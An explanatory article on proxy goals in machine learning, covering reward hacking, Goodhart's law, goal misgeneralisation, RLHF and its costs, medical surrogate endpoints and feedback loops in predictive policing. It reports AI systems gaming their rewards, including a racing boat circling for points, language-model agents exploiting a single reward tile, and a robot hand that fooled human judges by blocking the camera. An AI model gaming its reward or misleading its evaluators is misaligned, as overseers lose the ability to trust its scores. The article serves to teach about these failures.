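# Proxy goals in machine learning: why training uses what is easy to measure, and how the result departs from what was intended

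## What a proxy goal is

In machine learning, a proxy goal is a measurable quantity that developers train a system to improve because they cannot directly measure the outcome they want. For example, a police department that wants less crime may use reported crime as a proxy, and a company that wants its chatbot to help people may use how highly they rate its answers. Both proxies come as numbers that a computer can process. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano based a well-known forecast on pairs like these, each made up of a desired outcome and its measurable proxy.

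Using a proxy often works well enough that people give it little thought. It becomes a problem when a system's score on the proxy keeps improving while the intended outcome stays the same or gets worse.

### How training uses a number

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a model to detect traffic lights in photographs, developers collect photographs and record the right answer for each, called its label. The parameters are more or less random at first, so the model's predictions are poor. The training program compares the predictions with the labels, calculates which small change to each parameter would have made the predictions slightly better, makes those changes, and repeats the process, often millions of times. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes this as "gradually tweaking the model parameters". The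 number that guides the tweaking is the objective function. Here it measures how badly the predictions miss the labels, and training lowers it. In other systems it is a score that training raises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that this difference is only a convention, since a simple transformation turns one into the other.

Some systems have to act where there may be no list of right answers. Nobody can write down the correct arm movements for a household robot in every kitchen, for example. The robot can instead learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. It tries an action and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to put away a mug, with positive rewards for actions that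 bring it closer to placing the mug in the sink and negative rewards for breaking it. The robot's rule for choosing its next action is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, so the robot can learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward if it leads to enough reward later.

Whether a system predicts or acts, developers can convey what they want to it only through the objective function. The intended outcome is what they want to happen in the world. In Rudner and Toner's mug example, the intended outcome is that the mug gets from one place to another within a certain time, without damage to it or anything else. The objective function that the developers write is cruder. It might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or leaving the mug in the wrong place. Training doesn't account for anything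 the objective function omits. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible, so it hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

Using a proxy is not in itself a mistake. Rudner and Toner observe that many of the tasks on which machine learning has advanced furthest have good-enough proxies. Making few errors on a fixed collection of images is a proxy for being able to recognise any image. Predicting the next word of a text has turned out to be a powerful, if imperfect, proxy for giving a sensible reply.

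### The CoastRunners boat

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described the standard example of a proxy going wrong in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the aim to be finishing fast and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

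The trained agent did not finish the course. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than any normal run of the course could have earned.

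The intended outcome was a fast finish, the proxy was the points from targets, and training produced a policy that circled in the lagoon. Measured by the objective function, training had succeeded. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the objective in a way that fails to achieve the intended outcome.

OpenAI's assumption was reasonable for human players. They pass the targets on their way to the finish line, so a good score and a good race tend to go together. Points along the route also let an agent start learning long before it completes a lap. Rewarding intermediate steps in this way is usually called reward shaping, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites the boat as a case where it backfired because the reward turned hitting targets, a means to finishing, into an end. An agent learning by trial and error also tries turns that no human racer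 would bother with, and training reinforces whichever ones earn more reward.

One agent in one game is an anecdote. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, have since reproduced the effect in a setting where they could measure both quantities. They trained language models on a toy boat race, a small grid with arrow tiles that pay out when the boat crosses them in the right direction. A separate hidden score recorded how well the boat did at the task the designers had in mind, which was to complete laps, and training never used it. Before training, the models did badly on both scores and showed no gap of this kind between them. After it, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had settled into stepping on and off a single arrow tile. They collected about 22 points of visible reward and ended near zero on the hidden score, where full laps earn about 50. (A limited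 budget cut the 14-billion-parameter run short.)

Çağatan and Zhao also tested a much larger model without training it on the game, and it did drive laps, getting 48 on the hidden score and 24 in visible reward. The visible reward, which training used, was therefore nearly the same for a boat that raced and a boat that jiggled in place. The failure in the lagoon was slightly different, because circling there scored higher than finishing the race. In the grid, Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, because the models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap.

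Nine years later, Clark returned to the boat in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), arguing that there is no difference between it and a language model trained on some reward that correlates with being helpful. The mechanism may well be the same, but the boat example cannot establish how large the gap between the reward and what was intended becomes in a chatbot.

### Good on ordinary behaviour, bad under pressure

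*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of the same pattern that can be checked by hand. A text generator can give three answers to a question. The reward is meant to measure quality, but it also gives some weight to a feature unrelated to quality, and the rarest answer has a lot of that feature.

| Answer | How often it appears | True quality (q) | Irrelevant feature (s) | Reward (0.6q + 0.4s) |
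|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A developer who sampled the generator's answers and compared reward with quality would be pleased to find a correlation of about 0.88, even though the worst answer gets the highest reward.

How much harm this does depends on how strongly the developer optimizes for the reward. Suppose she draws several answers at random and keeps the one with the highest reward. The averages for the answer she keeps follow from the numbers above.

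| Answers drawn | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little selection improves quality because it mostly removes answer B. By 20 draws there is a one-in-three chance that C has turned up, and quality has fallen back to roughly its starting level. At 100 draws, C is selected almost nine times in ten. The reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward would see steady progress. Each row of the table applies more optimisation pressure, which is how far training or selection pushes a system towards high scores on its objective.

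*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. A proxy can therefore give quite different scores from the true objective and still be sound, provided it ranks every output the same way. In the example, the reward correctly ranks A above B, and those two answers make up 98 per cent of what the generator produces. It misranks only an answer that rarely appeared until outputs were selected for high scores.

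Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. It comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks tried to hold down inflation by setting targets for the money supply, which had moved in step with incomes, but the relationship broke down once they relied on it. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the law to a paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart from a conference it held in Sydney in July 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his statement that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", then sorts the law into several forms. In an economy, banks and borrowers can change their behaviour in response to the target. A measure can also fail without any such response, as in the three-answer example,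 where the answers stay the same and the failure comes only from selecting among them.

### Wrong objective, or wrongly learned goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its objective is right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the usual example, another video game. The researchers rewarded the agent if and only if it collected a coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. During training the coin usually sat at the end of the level. When they moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level as skilfully as before. It had learned a goal that coincided with collecting the coin only in training.

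In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When a bot that always took a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed that bot too and accumulated more and more negative reward.

The score is usually enough to tell which failure has occurred. The CoastRunners boat scored higher than people did, so its objective was at fault. The sphere-visiting agent did very badly by its own reward, so it had learned something other than its objective. The two failures also need different remedies. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained only on short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept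 collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Longer training episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this. More varied experience of CoastRunners would only have made the boat better at circling the lagoon, because circling earned more points than heading for the finish line.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two failures can occur together. Maier and colleagues argue that neither ever fully disappears, because a finite model trained on finite data never satisfies its objective exactly and no formula captures everything a developer meant. The cases in the following sections all concern the objective: the systems became good at what the developers scored, but the score measured the wrong thing.

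### Labels to predict and rewards to pursue

The CoastRunners proxy was a reward, but a proxy can also be a label, which fails in a different way. Amazon wanted to find strong job candidates, so it built a tool to rate résumés from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired in the past. The tool learned to recognise résumés that resembled those of past hires. According to Rudner and Toner, the engineers discovered after several months that it had picked up the gender disparity in the company's hiring and gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

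The tool reproduced labels that were systematically off; it did not search for loopholes. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) warns that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that this source of bias is harder to detect than others. One reason is that the routine check on a predictive model measures its accuracy on examples it did not train on. Those examples carry the same kind of label, so a model that faithfully reproduces bad labels passes the check.

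A predictor can do no better than match its labels, and any gap between those labels and the intended outcome is in the data before training starts. A policy trained on a reward may begin with a small gap that widens as optimization pressure rises, as in the hundred-draw row above. This can happen because the policy is scored on its own outputs, so training can move it towards outputs that nobody examined when designing the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason reward hacking is a central concern for language models trained on people's preferences. Careful inspection of the data might have caught Amazon's problem before training, but inspecting the scores of human CoastRunners players would have revealed nothing wrong.

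The two uses overlap because people act on predictions. When a video platform predicts what people will click and then shows them the videos they are most likely to click, clicks go from being a label to something close to a reward. Chatbot developers do this explicitly in two steps, first training one model to predict people's ratings and then using its predictions as the reward for another.

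## Why training needs feedback that is cheap, fast and plentiful

Developers train on proxies because training uses thousands or millions of scores, and very few of the outcomes people care about can be scored that often. A person can recognise a good dinner or a well-run hospital without putting a number on it, but training can't use that judgment until someone turns it into a number. The number has to meet several other conditions too, because of how training works.

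### What training asks of a score

Training needs a single number for judging whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. If a developer wants replies to be both accurate and kind, someone has to decide how much kindness makes up for an error.

Every attempt also needs its own score, since the system learns nothing from an attempt without one. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, explain that common methods compare several attempts at the same task and make the better ones more likely. The scores therefore have to differ, and if the model always fails or always solves a task, it learns nothing from the comparison. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

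The score has to arrive soon after the action because training runs in rounds, and a new round can't start until the last one has been scored. In each round, the system makes a batch of attempts, the program scores them and adjusts the parameters, and the adjusted system then makes the next batch.

Consistent scoring matters because training treats any difference between two scores as a difference in quality between two attempts. If the same answer gets 0.9 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, the program needs many more attempts to average out the noise.

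Finally, training needs a way to score outputs that nobody has produced before. This matters less for a system that only predicts. Amazon's résumé tool, for example, could learn from a fixed set of past decisions. But a policy produces new outputs in every round, and past records don't include their results, so its reward has to be a procedure that can score any output.

Most outcomes people want fail at least one of these conditions.

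| Intended outcome | A number? | For every attempt? | Soon? | Consistent? | For new outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer to a sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A patient alive in five years | Yes | Only with follow-up | No | Yes | Only by treating someone |
| Less crime in a district | Yes | No, some crime stays hidden | After months | Only if recording stays the same | Only by changing the policing |
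| A helpful reply | No natural unit | Only if someone judges it | Sometimes | People disagree | Only by asking someone again |

Survival is as objective as any outcome in the table, but it makes a poor training signal because it takes five years to observe. The reason an outcome is hard to train on also suggests which proxy to use. Developers replace a slow outcome with an early sign of it, and a hidden one with whatever people recorded. For an outcome with no natural unit, they ask people for ratings.

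### A feedback budget

The cost of each score matters because training can require so many of them. In an invented example, a company trains a model on 10,000 tasks with 100 attempts at each, so it has a million attempts to score. If experts take half an hour to judge each attempt and earn 50 dollars an hour, the judging takes 500,000 hours and costs 25 million dollars. A program that checks each attempt for a tenth of a cent would score them all for 1,000 dollars.

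The company can finish the judging sooner by hiring more experts. Working full time, 250 experts take about a year and 2,500 take about five weeks, and the work costs 25 million dollars either way.

Now suppose the outcome takes a year to appear, as it might if the model recommends medical treatments or teaching plans. Training in 100 rounds of 10,000 attempts would then take 100 years, because each round needs the results of the one before. Hiring more people wouldn't shorten this. The company could make all million attempts at once and have every result within a year, but the attempts would all come from the untrained model. It could use those results to train a predictor of outcomes, but as the model changed, it would start producing outputs unlike any the predictor was trained on. The company would then have to trust the predictor anyway or wait another year for new results. To train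 in many rounds within a reasonable time, it needs something it can measure sooner.

### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to do a lot of training with a small amount of human judgement (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write a suitable reward in terms of the robot's sensors. A person could watch the robot and reward it directly, but reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to judge all of it would have cost far too much.

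The system showed a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picked the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell. A separate network, the reward predictor, learned from these choices to score any moment of behaviour, and the agent trained on those scores. The comparisons and the training of both the predictor and the agent ran at the same time, so people kept seeing new behaviour and their choices kept correcting the predictor.

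The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. To get from comparisons to numbers, they assumed that people pick the better clip more reliably when the difference is larger. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A one-point lead gives a probability of 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Chess ratings use a similar rule to estimate who will win a game. Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

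People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour, and the predictor scored the rest. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share judged by people at about 0.1 per cent.

To test this, the researchers used simulated robots and Atari games that already had a reward. They hid the reward from the agent and used it only to check the results. This made it a held-out measure, meaning a better measure of the intended outcome that developers keep out of training. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained by the same method on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because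 the short clips confused the people judging them.

The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no existing reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

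The method brought the cost of human labour close to the cost of computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about 25 dollars for computing and about 36 dollars for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage.

The predictor was reliable only near the behaviour that people had judged. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, so the same volley went on indefinitely. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent keeps reaching situations on which the predictor has had no feedback. The predictor still gives every new output a score, but it can overestimate the reward in these situations.

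More feedback might not have fixed the other well-known failure, in which a robot hand was meant to grasp an object and people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. In Pong the predictor was wrong about what people would prefer, but here the people themselves were mistaken, so even a perfect predictor of their choices could have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

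### From human labels to automatic checks

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text, to make it follow instructions instead. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback for the resulting models, InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

| Stage of training | Prompts | What people supplied for each prompt |
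|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | about 13,000 | An example answer |
| Training the reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of the model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | Nothing |

The contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each prompt. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so 33,000 prompts would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, as the reward predictor had for the backflips, and it supplied all the scores in the last stage. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

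Contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, but their judgments worked well enough as a proxy that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Developers have since moved much of their training to tasks that a program can check. Barber and Denain trace this to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. *CAPE* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason from compiler feedback and rewards for correct mathematics, without a model of human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal proofs, factual questions and games as suitable tasks.

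*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a program gives the same score every time, instantly and almost for free. It advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, and acknowledges that most of its own examples were chosen partly because a program could check them. The cost of scoring therefore affects which abilities developers train. The founder of one company that builds training tasks told Barber and Denain that AI developers concentrate on work that is valuable and quantifiable, such as filing expense reports.

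A checker is still a proxy, because a program can pass its tests without working properly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

Most open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no checker of this kind, so developers often have another AI model grade the answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early example, used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer, because human-written rubrics were scarce.

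*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for turning a rubric into a reward. The program adds up the weights of the good criteria an answer meets and the bad ones it avoids, then divides by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and 2 for avoiding a dangerous combination. An answer that names the right drug and avoids the dangerous combination but leaves out the dose scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

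A grading model can score every new answer within seconds, but the score depends on the model's estimate of what people would want, including any blind spots in that estimate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that researchers usually rely on a single grading model and treat the choice as a fixed technical detail.

People still do a great deal of the work, but much of it has shifted from scoring individual attempts to writing tasks and the checks for them. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said a task costs 200 to 2,000 dollars. Many tasks also need a realistic setting, such as a copy of a website for the model to practise on. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that these copies often cost about 20,000 dollars each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about 300,000 dollars for a good copy of a complex product like the messaging program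 Slack.

The 1,000 dollars in the invented budget covered running the automatic check but not writing it. At 200 to 2,000 dollars each, 10,000 tasks cost 2 million to 20 million dollars, and the top of that range is close to the 25 million for expert judges. With automatic checks, though, the company can still reuse the tasks to train its next model, and it doesn't have to wait for anyone to score the attempts.

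The total demand for human time is also large. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a supplier claims that its network provided 2.5 million expert hours in a single quarter. That is five times the invented budget, though the supplier has a commercial interest in the claim.

Whether this spending exceeds the cost of computing depends on which computing is counted. ddkang argues in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data costs more than the computing used for training. Barber and Denain compare spending on training environments with a company's entire research computing, which costs much more. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, compared with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

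### Numbers an organisation already has

Some reasons for choosing a proxy, such as the data already existing, have little to do with how training works. Amazon had records of the people it had hired, but it would have needed to hire some of the rejected applicants to learn how well they would have done.

A shared measure also lets researchers compare systems, which encourages them to choose tasks that are easy to score. Public language datasets focus on tasks such as classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically. Ouyang and colleagues found that these tasks made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. When they trained GPT-3 on each of two large collections of public datasets, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of either resulting model nearly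 four times out of five.

A number is also easier to defend and audit than an expert's overall judgement, even when the judgement is closer to what the organisation wants. A manager can set a target and check later whether staff met it, and an outsider can recompute the figure.

### How medicine tests a substitute measure

Medical researchers also face slow outcomes, and they have worked out what evidence would justify using a faster measure. *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints In Clinical Trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes the direct measures of a treatment as how patients feel, function and survive. A trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measure that they expect to predict the outcome.

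In *Surrogate endpoints*, Ellenberg (1993) writes that a surrogate can be quicker, cheaper and easier to observe than the outcome it stands in for. Her example of a good surrogate is blood pressure. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that this reduces heart attacks and strokes. A trial of a new blood-pressure drug therefore only needs to show that it lowers blood pressure.

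The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a misleading surrogate. After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra, early beats are at greater risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress those beats, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also save lives. The researchers first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed to continue on a drug or take a placebo.

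The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0 per cent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, which Journal Watch summarises, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died and 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, in every patient in the comparison, but they more than doubled the death rate.

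Patients with fewer extra beats did tend to live longer, but that doesn't show that a drug which removes the beats will make a patient live longer. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, therefore calls for two kinds of evidence. The first is that the surrogate is strongly associated with the outcome among individuals. The second is that, across trials, the effect of treatment on the surrogate is strongly correlated with its effect on the outcome. A meta-analysis of randomised trials provides the second kind of evidence for systolic blood pressure.

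Ellenberg warns that even a validated surrogate suited to one class of drugs may fail for drugs that work in a different way. The companion guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, asks researchers for evidence that applies to their treatment, disease and patients. Evidence that a surrogate failed may not apply everywhere either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have extended CAST's result too far, to heart conditions that the trial never studied.

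Machine-learning developers can make the same mistake as the doctors who trusted the extra beats. A developer who samples a model's ordinary answers and finds that reward and quality are correlated has shown this only for those answers. The text generator with three possible answers would have passed that check, yet strong selection for reward made its answers worse. A developer can run the equivalent of a treatment trial by training against the proxy and checking whether the held-out measure also improves. Christiano and colleagues could do this because Atari games have a true score.

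Ellenberg's warning is also harder to follow in training, because a policy changes in every round, while a drug's chemistry stays the same after its trial. The policy may develop a new way to raise its score, as the robot hand did by moving in front of the camera. A proxy that tracked the intended outcome early in training may not track it later, so developers have to keep checking.

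## Reported crime as a stand-in for crime

Police forces judged their work by reported crime long before anyone trained software on it, and criminologists have spent decades measuring how much it differs from actual crime. Software learns to predict the number of reported crimes, and police commanders come under pressure to lower it.

### From a crime to a record

For a crime to enter the statistics, someone first has to notice it, which a shopkeeper who never counts the stock may not do. Someone then has to tell the police, unless an officer sees it happen. Finally, the police have to accept the report and file it under an offence. Some crimes are lost at each step, and the losses compound. If people notice 90 per cent of some kind of theft and report half of what they notice, and the police record 90 per cent of those reports, the database holds about 40 per cent of the thefts.

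*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes about 80 per cent of crime reports to victims or witnesses and about 6 per cent to police on the scene. Offenders, alarm systems and other officials supply most of the rest. Class and race affect both reporting and recording. In Kensington, for example, the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

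The US Bureau of Justice Statistics runs the National Crime Victimization Survey to estimate how much crime police records miss. Interviewers ask people aged 12 and over, in a sample of households, which crimes they suffered in the previous six months and whether the police learned of them. The survey can't cover murder. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that the police learned of 48 per cent of violent crimes and 30 per cent of property crimes that year. Wang and Thompson (2025), in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, combined four years of interviews to compare reporting in the city and the country.

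| Offence | Reported, 2023 | Reported, 2024 | City residents, 2020–23 | Rural residents, 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | 63% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | 50% | 56% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% | 42% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | 32% | 46% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% | 20% | 31% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% | 13% | 52% |

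People report most car thefts, partly because insurers want a police report. Victims of other crimes may not report them because they fear reprisals, think the police won't help, or consider the matter private or trivial. The swings in robbery and sexual assault between 2023 and 2024 passed the Bureau's significance tests, but I would be wary of reading them as real changes in behaviour.

The survey reaches few victims of either crime, and in 2024 the Bureau used only half its usual sample for these figures, so the four-year averages are steadier.

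The Bureau gave the other half of the 2024 sample a new questionnaire, and the results show how much a survey's estimates depend on its questions. The new version picks up far more crime, especially the kinds that people often don't report (Asher, 2026, *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*). The new questionnaire puts rapes and sexual assaults in 2024 at about 911,000 (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*), compared with 561,000 from the old one. The two estimates for robbery are within 3 per cent of each other.

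Missing records would do little harm to a comparison between districts if every district lost the same share. The city and rural columns show that they don't. Take a city area with 1,400 thefts and a rural area with 1,000. At the reporting rates in the table, the police hear about roughly 290 thefts in the city area and 310 in the rural one, so the records rank the two areas in the wrong order. (The survey sorts people by where they live, not where the crime happened, so this is only an approximation.)

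### What PredPol learns

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, so that police can patrol there. The best-known product was PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, the software took in the type, place and time of each recorded crime. It then marked small squares on a map for officers to visit.

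The algorithm came from earthquake research. A burglary raises the chance of another one nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect fades with time. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected rate of incidents in an area at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, which happened at times tᵢ. Each incident sets off θ more on average, and ω is how fast the effect fades. With θ at 0.3 and ω at 0.1 per day, a burglary today raises the expected rate by 0.03 incidents per day at first and by about half that after a week.

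The program fits these numbers to recorded incidents, so it learns to predict where residents will report crimes or officers will find them. Ensign and colleagues criticise PredPol for treating these predictions as predictions of where crime will happen. As with Amazon's résumé tool, checking the predictions against more records of the same kind can't show the difference.

A better label would have to cover unreported crimes and give a date and a street for each crime. The victim survey covers unreported crimes, but its 2025 edition included interviews with 101,980 of about 134 million households, or one in 1,300. Many neighbourhoods would have one interview a year, or none.

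Researchers can still look for areas where the records seem unusual. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime records. An auditor could use this comparison to choose which areas to investigate, but according to the paper, an unusual profile is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

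### Two districts and one patrol

The records are even less reliable when they come from patrols. Ensign and colleagues call an incident "discovered" if an officer finds it on patrol and "reported" if a resident calls it in. Their simplest model has one officer, two districts and no calls from residents.

The model represents each recorded crime as a ball in an urn, red for district A and black for district B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

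Suppose the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black ones, and the officer finds a crime on half her visits to either district. The districts have equal crime, and A's lead is an accident of the old records. She has a 60 per cent chance of going to A. If she finds a crime there, the count becomes 7 to 4 and her chance of returning to A rises to 64 per cent. If she finds one in B instead, her chance of going to A falls to 55 per cent. Her average chance of going to A, weighted by how often each outcome happens, stays at exactly 60 per cent.

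Nothing pulls the urn back towards an even split. After 1,000 more records, the average count is 606 to 404, so the gap between two districts with the same amount of crime has grown from 2 to 202. Individual runs vary widely, and each settles on a long-run share that depends on luck and the starting counts. These shares follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution, which gives District A roughly a one-in-four chance of settling above 70 per cent of the patrols and a similar chance of settling below half. Choosing where to patrol by coin toss would have shown that the two districts had equal crime.

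Ensign and colleagues prove that if two districts' crime rates differ at all, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate. In their example, the chance of finding crime is 10 per cent in one district and 11 per cent in the other. The shift can take a very long time, however. At these rates, if each district starts with 10 records and the counts follow their average growth, the split reaches two to one after about 30,000 records in total and nine to one after about 350 billion.

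The drift is much faster when the rates are further apart and old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimated rates of drug use from two parts of Oakland, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and removed 1 per cent of the balls each day. The area with the higher rate should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

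Their correction gives less weight to crimes discovered in places the police patrol more heavily. Suppose the officer makes 90 visits to A and 10 to B, and again finds a crime on half of them. She has 45 records from A and 5 from B. If she keeps each record from A with a probability of 10 per cent and each record from B with a probability of 90 per cent, she is left with an average of 4.5 from each, which matches the equal crime in the two places. With this correction, the simulated urns settled at about the right split. A police force could apply it without access to the program's code, because it only filters the data going in. The force should not filter residents' calls, since those don't depend on where the officer went.

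### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already demonstrated the loop with PredPol's published algorithm. They gave it Oakland's 2010 drug-crime records and had it predict where drug crime would occur in 2011 (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). For comparison, they used national survey data and a simulated population matching the city's to estimate where drug users lived. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

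Ensign and colleagues reused these data. In their starting counts, the area with the most records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated daily drug use was 3.69 incidents in the first area and 2.36 in the second, so the first had 87 times as many records but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

One objection is that dealers may not sell drugs near where users live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the research group where Lum and Isaac did the work, replies that about 65 per cent of the records were for possession, which is more likely to occur near home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on those estimates. If officers find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them, the algorithm will send them there more often, even if the original data were representative.

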